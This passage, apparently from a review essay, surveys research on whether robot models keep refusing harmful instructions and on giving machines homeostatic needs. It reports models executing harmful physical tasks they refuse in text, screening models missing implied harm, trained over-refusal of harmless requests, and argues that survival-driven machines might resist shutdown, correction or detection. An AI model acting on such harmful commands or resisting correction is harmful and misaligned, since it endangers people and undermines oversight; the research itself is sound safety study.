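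Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, looked instead at whether the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They added a reason to each of five simulated kitchen tasks. For example, "turn on the stove" came with either a harmless story about someone warming up the kitchen before dinner or one of three versions of a plan to burn a cat. In the first version, the speaker only hints at the harm by complaining that the cat sits on the stove and should learn not to. In the second, the speaker says the heat will burn the cat's paws, and in the third, the speaker says that this is the aim.

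π0.5 did what it was told in 97.1 percent of the trials with a harmless reason and in 95.4 to 96.6 percent of those with a harmful one. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, failed all 560 trials that included a reason of either kind. It could do the tasks when the instruction was short, so it was unable to handle the extra sentence and had not objected to the harm.

The researchers then trained linear probes to separate the harmful instructions from the harmless ones. They measured how often a probe gave a randomly chosen harmful instruction a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, which would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The result was almost 1 on the source VLMs and lower after robot training.

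| Comparison | Harm implied | Harm stated as fact | Harm announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic to OpenVLA-OFT | −0.27 | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| PaliGemma to π0.5 | −0.20 | −0.17 | −0.03 |

This is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of robot training, and the drop appeared in both families of models. But the drop may have little to do with morality. A classifier using only which words occurred in the instructions scored 0.97 to 1.00, so the probes could have been detecting vocabulary. Robot training may also have made the models worse at representing long sentences in general, which would explain why OpenVLA-OFT failed whenever the instruction included a reason. Probes for something neutral, such as whether the story mentions a dinner guest, would show whether information about harm is lost faster than other information. Both VLAs had also trained on the benchmark's own short instructions,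 and neither was compared with a model given the same amount of another kind of training.

If a robot cannot refuse unsafe instructions, a separate system has to stop it. Karne and Balaji tested three language models that companies use to screen requests to chatbots. The models flagged at least 92 percent of requests that stated a harm openly but no more than 6 percent of those that only implied one. Human readers recognised harmful intent in 82 percent of the implied cases. *HazardArena* (2026) describes a vision-language model that checks both the scene and the instruction before the robot acts. The larger of two models tested in this role stopped 83 percent of unsafe tasks, but also 14 percent of safe ones.

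### Training a robot to avoid accidents

Developers can also train for safety directly. According to *VLSA* (2025), a method called SafeVLA builds safety constraints into reinforcement learning. Methods of this type usually give the robot a cost for unsafe events as well as a reward for success. In simplified form, the objective is

maximise expected reward − λ × expected cost,

where λ sets how much safety counts. Suppose a robot earns 1 for putting a cup on a shelf, bumping into a vase costs 0.4, and λ is 1. Finishing the task and hitting the vase scores 0.6, while stopping scores 0, so the robot learns to hit the vase if it can find no other route. Raising λ to 3 would reverse the choice, but it could also make the robot too timid to do much. *VLSA* makes a related criticism, that penalties of this kind leave safety as one aim among others instead of a firm limit.

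*ShieldVLA* (2026) instead estimates from camera images whether the robot is still in a safe region. It trains the robot to pursue rewards only there and to recover when it gets close to danger. A vision-language model supplies the safety scores, so people don't have to label each step. Across five benchmarks, this method reduced the safety cost by an average of 57 percent compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13.

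These methods make movements safer, which is different from judging what a movement is for. A robot that never bumps into anything could still turn on a stove while a cat is sitting on it. Training on human preferences, which is how companies teach chatbots to refuse requests, is harder with robots. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* points out that feedback from physical trials is expensive to collect and that unsafe exploration has physical consequences.

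### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind has published more safety tests for robot models than most developers, under the name ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, along with "constitutions", sets of written rules that a model uses to judge what a robot should do.

*Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that on these tests Gemini Robotics-ER, a VLM that Google adapted for reasoning about physical scenes, agreed with people's safety judgements about as often as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash did. Google presents this as initial assurance that its usual safety standards carry over to robotics. But Google had also trained Gemini Robotics-ER on questions of the same type, which could have hidden a drop in agreement caused by the rest of the training. The result also applies to a model that answers questions,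 not the one that moves the arm.

The second version of the benchmark is harder. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) based its scenarios on hospital records of real injuries and on rules for industrial robots. It has three parts:

- **319 written scenarios.** In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model must name the likely injury, judge how severe it would be, and say whether a proposed action would help.
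- **287 generated videos.** The model must identify the danger and the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury.
- **164 images with a rule about the robot's body.** Given a weight limit, for example, the model must point to the objects that the robot can safely lift.

The best models of September 2025 named the likely injury in 92.3 percent of the written scenarios, but judged the effect of an action correctly 74 percent of the time. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising dangers was 40 percentage points lower in the videos than in the text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. The videos show different scenarios from the text, so some of that gap may be due to harder questions. In the third part, the models broke the rule in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. A model given additional training on such rules, with written reasoning, broke them less often than any of the others.

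ASIMOV mostly tests whether a model can recognise danger. A model can correctly identify a pill as poisonous and still hand it over when told to, so high scores don't show that it would refuse. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) says that building on Gemini ensures that the robot models follow Gemini's policies on harmful content. The studies of image training are a reason to check this after each stage of training. Google added a test called ASIMOV-Agentic with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, according to *ARC* (2026).

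### The same dilemma as text and as a picture

The remaining experiments change no weights. They give one model the same problem in different forms.

In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six VLMs moral dilemmas as a short text, as the model's own written description of a picture, and as the picture with the dilemma printed on it. In one set of dilemmas, acting would sacrifice some people to save others. The ratio ranged from ten people sacrificed for each one saved to one sacrificed for every ten saved.

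With text, most models chose to act more often when acting saved more people. Llama 3.2 90B acted about 10 percent of the time at the worst ratio and 60 percent at the best, but with pictures it acted 30 to 35 percent of the time whatever the ratio. LLaVA-1.6 34B rarely acted with text but nearly always did with pictures. Written descriptions of the pictures gave much the same results as the short texts, so the extra detail in the pictures doesn't explain the change.

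The pictures also made several models more likely to act when they would benefit personally. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured its own gain more than the other models did, but its answers were fairly consistent across the three forms. Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

Yang and colleagues conclude that vision triggers something like human intuition and overrides careful reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the models use information from pictures less reliably. They could read the printed dilemma, but they may not have used its numbers when choosing. Their choices would then stay the same when the numbers changed, just as they would if the models no longer treated the numbers as morally relevant. The researchers also count it as a failure that preferences between groups largely disappeared with pictures. That is reasonable for choices between a person and an animal,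 but with text the models also preferred women to men and poor people to rich ones, and many people would welcome the loss of those preferences.

Pictures have less effect on plainly harmful requests. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models on the same harmful text with different images or none. Five refused more than 90 percent of the time in every condition, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals fell from 90.7 percent with text alone to 76.9 percent with a harmful image. *MSTS* (2025) compared written requests with equivalent versions that make sense only with an image. One small model gave unsafe answers to 7.3 percent of the requests with images and 2.5 percent of the written ones, while GPT-4o did so for 1.0 percent of each.

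### Refusing in words and refusing in actions

The form of the answer matters more than the form of the question. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) put 15,401 harmful questions about images to five VLMs. Each model had to answer once in words and once by marking a point or box on the image, as a robot might do to choose an object. One question was which object would roll off a conveyor belt and injure somebody.

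| Type of request | Refused in words | Refused when pointing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Social stereotypes | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Physical danger | 43.8% | 12.7% |

The image and the intent were the same each time, so neither explains the gap. One model, VisionReasoner, wrote out its reasoning before responding. On the questions about stereotypes, that reasoning supported refusing 64.5 percent of the time, but the model marked a target in more than 99 percent of cases.

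When Shayegani and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on refusals in words alone, its refusal rate for direct harms in the pointing format fell from 9.7 to 1.8 percent. Training on refusals in the pointing format raised that rate to 94.2 percent, and raised refusals in words too. The model had apparently learned refusal as a pattern of writing, and needed separate examples to refuse in another format. The version trained on pointing refusals also refused 55 percent of the harmless requests in another test, up from 15.3 percent, but training on a broader mixture of data limited this to 24.7 percent.

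*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with robots. It tested seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on five tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a power bank in water. The table shows how often the models refused on safety grounds in text and in simulation.

| What the model had to do | Refused |
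|---|---|
| Give a user written instructions | 73% |
| Write a plan, having been told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Write a program that moves the robot, without images | 25% |
| Move the gripper, using camera images | 19% |
| Move the gripper, using camera images and a list of the objects | 18% |
| Set the joint angles, using camera images | 19% |

Telling a model that it had a robot body made it slightly more cautious, so this doesn't explain the drop in refusals. Images can't be the main cause either, because refusals had already fallen to 25 percent when the models wrote programs without images. Given the same list of objects, the models refused the burner, toaster and power bank tasks in 172 of 210 written plans but in none of the trials in which they moved the gripper, so a lack of information alone doesn't explain the drop.

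When six of the models controlled the gripper of a real robot, they refused 18 percent of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but none of the robot trials. In the 174 trials where a model complied with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, explosions or fire, although the same models cited these dangers in text. The models may give little thought to the result because they are working out where to move the gripper.

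One task asked the robot to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. Stabbing a doll does no serious harm, and both Claude models agreed to every written request from a user to do it. But on the real robot, this task drew the most refusals, often because a model could not rule out that the doll was a real infant. Seeing a scene can therefore make a model more cautious. The study used only one wording for each task and few trials per model, so the overall percentages depend heavily on the five tasks.

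None of these models had to learn a new skill between the written test and the robot test. If researchers had compared a chatbot's written answers with the behaviour of a robot model built from it, they might have blamed robot training for a 65-point drop caused by the change of task.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of the studies above gave a model a values questionnaire before and after embodied training, and none compared embodied training with an equal amount of other training. An experiment that did both would start from a VLM that already refuses harmful requests, since a model that never refused has no refusals to lose. Researchers would then train several copies, with the same number of examples and the same method:

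| Copy | Training data |
|---|---|
| Robot | Camera images, instructions and recorded movements |
| Images only | The same images and instructions, with questions about the scene instead of movements |
| Text only | Written descriptions of the scenes, with the same movements |
| Active | Rewards for the results of its own actions |
| Passive | The complete record of the active copy's experience |

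The movements should be described in words, and every copy's training data should include the same small share of ordinary conversation so that it can still answer questions afterwards. That conversation should contain no refusals, because refusals might hide the effect.

The main result would be the difference in refusal rates between the robot copy and the images-only copy, which would show the effect of learning movements. Comparing the robot copy with the text-only copy would show what the images contributed, and comparing the active and passive copies would show whether it matters who chooses the actions.

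Every copy should take the same tests in the same format as the original model. These should include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, dilemmas in text and pictures, and a values questionnaire with varied wording and answer order. Researchers should count unreadable replies separately, because a model that can no longer answer has neither refused nor agreed. They should also train each copy several times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

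Finally, the copies that control a robot should be tested on harmful instructions with an explicit option to stop. Without that option, researchers couldn't tell whether a robot kept moving because the model wouldn't refuse the task or because it had no way to refuse.

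## The proposal that a vulnerable body would give a machine values

The models that put a can of compressed air on a burner could have caused an explosion that wrecked the robot arm, but they did not depend on the arm for anything. Some neuroscientists think that a machine with a body to keep alive would behave differently, because the results of its actions would matter to it. Researchers have tried parts of this idea on small simulated agents. These agents reliably helped one another only when one agent's need also counted as the other's.

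### From staying alive to caring

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, begin by asking whose goals an intelligent machine pursues. With the later work that builds on it, their argument runs as follows:

1. Living things must keep internal states such as temperature and energy within limits, or they die. Biologists call this regulation homeostasis.
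2. In creatures with minds, feelings register how the regulation is going. Hunger, for example, reflects a lack of energy.
3. Things matter to a creature through its feelings, which let it judge what it does as good or bad for itself.
4. A machine that had to regulate a body at risk might acquire something like feelings, and so have goals of its own.
5. If it could also share in the feelings of others, it might care about them.

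The claim about living things is ordinary biology, and the claim about feelings is a theory Damasio has defended for decades, but the claims about machines are conjectures. Man and Damasio say only that a machine might acquire such motivation "under certain conditions". They also want it to have self-preservation as a "meta-goal", which makes survival part of the design.

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Antisocial Robots*, concentrate on care for others. They argue that work on artificial empathy has taught machines to recognise and imitate emotions while leaving out feeling, which encourages sociopathic behaviour. In their view, protecting people requires AI that is vulnerable as well as empathic. Damasio, a co-author, says that such an AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself", as Crable reports in *Can we prevent AI from acting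 like a sociopath?*

The comparison with sociopaths is also evidence against the proposal. Crable notes that human sociopaths do fear pain and punishment. They have vulnerable bodies and still lack concern for others, so a vulnerable body can't be enough to produce that concern.

### Reward from an energy level

To give a simulated agent needs, researchers usually use a homeostatic reward. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, define it in terms of a drive, which measures how far an internal state is from its ideal level, or set point:

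reward = drive before − drive after.

Suppose a robot's battery has a set point of 70 percent, and the drive is the distance between its current charge and that set point. Charging from 40 to 60 percent reduces the drive from 30 to 10, so the reward is 20. Charging from 65 to 85 percent increases the drive from 5 to 15, so the reward is −10. The robot therefore has no reason to keep charging without limit, although it might still guard the charger for later use.

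Many researchers square the distance between the robot's charge and its target, so the same amount of added charge brings a larger reward when the battery is lower. If the target is 70 percent, adding 20 points gives a reward of 900 − 100 = 800 when the robot starts at 40 percent, but 400 − 0 = 400 when it starts at 50 percent.

Later rewards count for less, so the robot also gets more reward by recovering quickly. Yoshida and colleagues show that maximising this reward is equivalent to minimising the total discounted distance from the set point. An agent can also learn to act before a need arises. In one simulation they describe, the agent learned to shiver when a bell signalled that cold was coming.

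### A network that depends on what it sees

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built a small network that classifies pictures of handwritten digits, and made its ability to learn depend on which digits it accepted. Accepting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered the network's learning rate, which sets how much it changes its weights after each example. Accepting a digit from 5 to 9 raised the rate. At regular intervals, the network tested two copies of itself on recent images, one with its current rate and one with the rate it would have after accepting the digit. It accepted the digit only if the new rate gave better results.

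The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that every picture of a 0 might now count as a 9. Without swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the network with needs. At 500 swaps per pass through the data, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to near chance, while the network with needs continued to improve.

This fits Man and Damasio's prediction that having needs would help machines cope with change, but the need may not have caused the improvement. The network compared learning rates on recent data and kept the better one, which a program could do without any digits to accept or reject. In the published pseudocode, a digit's effect also depends on how the network classifies it, so a misclassified digit can't change the learning rate in a way the network hasn't already tested. A comparison with a control network that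 tuned its rate directly, using the same test, would show whether vulnerability added anything.

### Whether agents feed their partners

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) studied helping in pairs of agents that need food. Their simplest game is based on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, can eat or pass food to a partner that has no other source of food. At each step, a well-fed agent has a 10 percent chance of becoming hungry unless it eats. The game ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

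The researchers compared possessors that knew nothing of the partner's state, possessors that could observe it, and possessors whose own drive was coupled to it:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive.

A fourth kind had both observation and coupling. An agent's own drive is about 3.0 when it is hungry and 0.05 when it is not. Without coupling, an agent that passes food to its partner gains nothing and takes on a 10 percent risk of hunger. With coupling, feeding a hungry partner lowers the agent's drive by about 1.5, while the risk of hunger raises it by only about 0.3 on average.

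Possessors without coupling rarely passed food, even when they could see that the partner was hungry. When possessors had coupling, both agents survived for long periods. Possessors that had coupling but couldn't observe the partner passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it. Those that could also observe the partner passed it more selectively.

In a second game, the possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares. In one version, it also had to infer the partner's energy level from five numbers representing an emotional expression. It learned to do this with a decoder, a small network trained on its own expressions and energy levels. The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived.

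| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| Sees the partner's decoded energy level | 342 | 295 |
| Coupled to the partner | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupled, and sees the expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Coupled, and sees the decoded energy level | 2,812 | 1,182 |

The margins of error were 26 to 36 steps without coupling and 368 to 802 with it. An unfed partner that starts at its set point would starve after about 333 steps, so the uncoupled possessors seem to have given almost no help.

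Helping therefore depended on coupling in every comparison. Even with the untrained decoder, which gave a meaningless reading of the partner's energy, coupled pairs survived at least three times as long as uncoupled ones. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and say it needs further study.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same pattern in a simpler agent with hand-written rules. In a corridor with food at one end and a partner at the other, the agent always helped with coupling and never without it. Helping lowered the agent's final energy from 0.745 to 0.605 and raised the partner's from 0.02 to 0.27. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal switched off the coupling or gave the agent a false reading of the partner's energy. When living used more energy, the agent did not help at any strength of coupling.

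These results show less about vulnerability than they seem to. In Yoshida and Man's games, the reward is the fall in the combined drive, so a coupled possessor receives its own reward plus half of its partner's. The researchers had in effect rewarded it for the partner's welfare. Sanyal says this is not true of the corridor agent, because the coupling changes the agent's estimate of its own condition and adds no separate reward for helping. But Sanyal points out that without coupling, information about the partner could not influence the agent's choices, so the uncoupled agent's failure to help follows from the design.

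In an earlier version of their study, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man conclude that helping seems to require a motive beyond each agent's own homeostasis. A useful control would be an agent with no needs of its own, rewarded only for keeping its partner fed. If that agent helped just as well, helping would not require a vulnerable body.

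Researchers can also give agents a social motive more directly. *[Social] Allostasis* (2025) describes simulated animals that need company as well as energy, with a set point for each. But a need for company isn't the same as care, since an agent could satisfy it by refusing to let someone leave.

### Whether self-interest can lead to care

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious version of the argument in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, where they try to derive care from self-preservation. They start from an agent that can be permanently damaged or destroyed. To survive for long in an unpredictable world, it should try to keep many options open, which they call empowerment. Empowerment is roughly how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later, so an agent loses all of it when it dies.

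Other agents can add to these options or remove them. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues argue that cooperation usually creates more options than conflict, so a far-sighted agent has reason to protect others. It may also come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself. They cite an experiment in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action to let a simulated pet move around more. The agent had no explicit goal of helping, but it was maximising the variety of future actions and states, and its representation included the pet's states. The pet's freedom therefore counted directly towards the agent's objective.

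Yoshida and Man's third game comes closer to testing the argument. Two agents moved around a field, and an accident could leave either one unable to move until the other fed it. Although each might later need the other's help, they didn't learn to help without coupling. This is weak evidence against the argument, because the agents gave little weight to distant rewards. Each had an accident about once in 2,000 steps, while their discount factor of 0.99 made a reward 1,000 steps away worth only 0.004 percent of an immediate one. Training agents with a higher discount factor in the same game would be a fairer test.

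Even if far-sighted agents cooperate, they have a reason to do so only while others are useful to them. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues mention care for the elderly as a use for such machines, but a frail person can do little to keep a robot running. Their idea that the robot would come to include the person in its sense of self would answer this objection, but it has the least evidence of any part of their argument.

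They also expect a vulnerable agent to be cautious about anything it can't undo. That seems plausible when the damage would be to its own prospects. It is less clear why the agent would avoid permanently harming someone else if doing so left its own options unchanged.

### Needs without kindness

The most serious objection is that needs may produce self-preservation without care for others. Many animals with vulnerable bodies treat others as rivals or food. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) agrees that values in living things come from the need to maintain themselves, but argues that natural selection also made organisms selfish because they had to compete for resources, which led to dominance hierarchies and wars.

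Heylighen thinks that language models are unlikely to seek power because they don't have to keep themselves running. Data centre staff supply the electricity, and if it failed, a model would do nothing to restore it. If he is right, giving machines needs could also give them a motive to seek power.

Man and Damasio's answer is to add empathy, so that a machine with interests of its own also understands the interests of others. The experiments suggest that this can work if designers couple an agent's needs to its partner's, but that an agent can have needs without this coupling. Even with it, an agent that gives its partner's hunger half the weight of its own will put itself first when both are equally hungry.

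Animals compete partly because evolution rewarded those that left the most offspring, and designers needn't build that pressure into machines. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues suggest that solitary animals may have settled on a strategy that works locally, even though cooperation would benefit them more. If so, whether agents become kind would depend on how much they need each other, and a body alone would not be enough.

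Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to survive might resist being switched off or corrected. They reply that powerful machines with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may accept correction because they share people's priorities. But even if a person and a machine both fear death, their interests conflict when the person wants to switch the machine off. Crable warns that threatening an AI with shutdown could encourage it to evade detection, and a machine built to fear its own end would always have that incentive.

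### Whether simulated needs are real

A programmer can call any number "hunger", and the agent's distress is only a change in that number. Man, Damasio and Neven make a similar criticism of earlier work, which had systems keep arbitrary values within a range. They think a need should affect how well the system works, as the digits affected the learning rate. Yoshida and Man's field game partly meets this standard, because a hungry agent loses the ability to move, but the simulation restarts when an agent dies.

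A need may affect an agent's behaviour without the agent feeling anything. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* distinguishes consciousness, or what it feels like to be a system, from what the system does. By that standard, fetching food for a partner doesn't show that an agent feels anything, and Sanyal explicitly makes no claim of empathy or consciousness.

Dependable helping may be enough for safety, even if the machine feels nothing. In that case, the part of Man and Damasio's argument that relies on feeling is unnecessary, and developers could reward helping directly. If machines designed to be vulnerable do feel, they would be obvious candidates for suffering. *Artificial consciousness* describes a proposal to suspend research on artificial consciousness until 2050 because a conscious machine might suffer.

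### Agents without language

These agents are tiny compared with language models. The network layers in Yoshida and Man's experiments had between 16 and 64 units, and the agents chose among a few actions. None of them had learned from text, so the results are weak evidence of how a homeostatic reward would change a language model.

*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes a simulated robot that provides the closest link to language. Lemhaouri, Cohen and Cañamero gave it variables for hunger, thirst and curiosity. It produced made-up two-syllable words and learned from a simulated caregiver's responses to connect them with its needs and with objects that satisfied them. The robot has a use for its word for food, but it knows only a few invented words.

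Robot models built from language models don't test the proposal either. Most learn by copying recorded movements, and a flat battery or a damaged gripper has no effect on that training. The underlying language models also already have what Heylighen calls "acquired preferences", absorbed from human writing and from people's ratings of their answers. A need for energy could strengthen those preferences or compete with them, and none of these experiments could show which.
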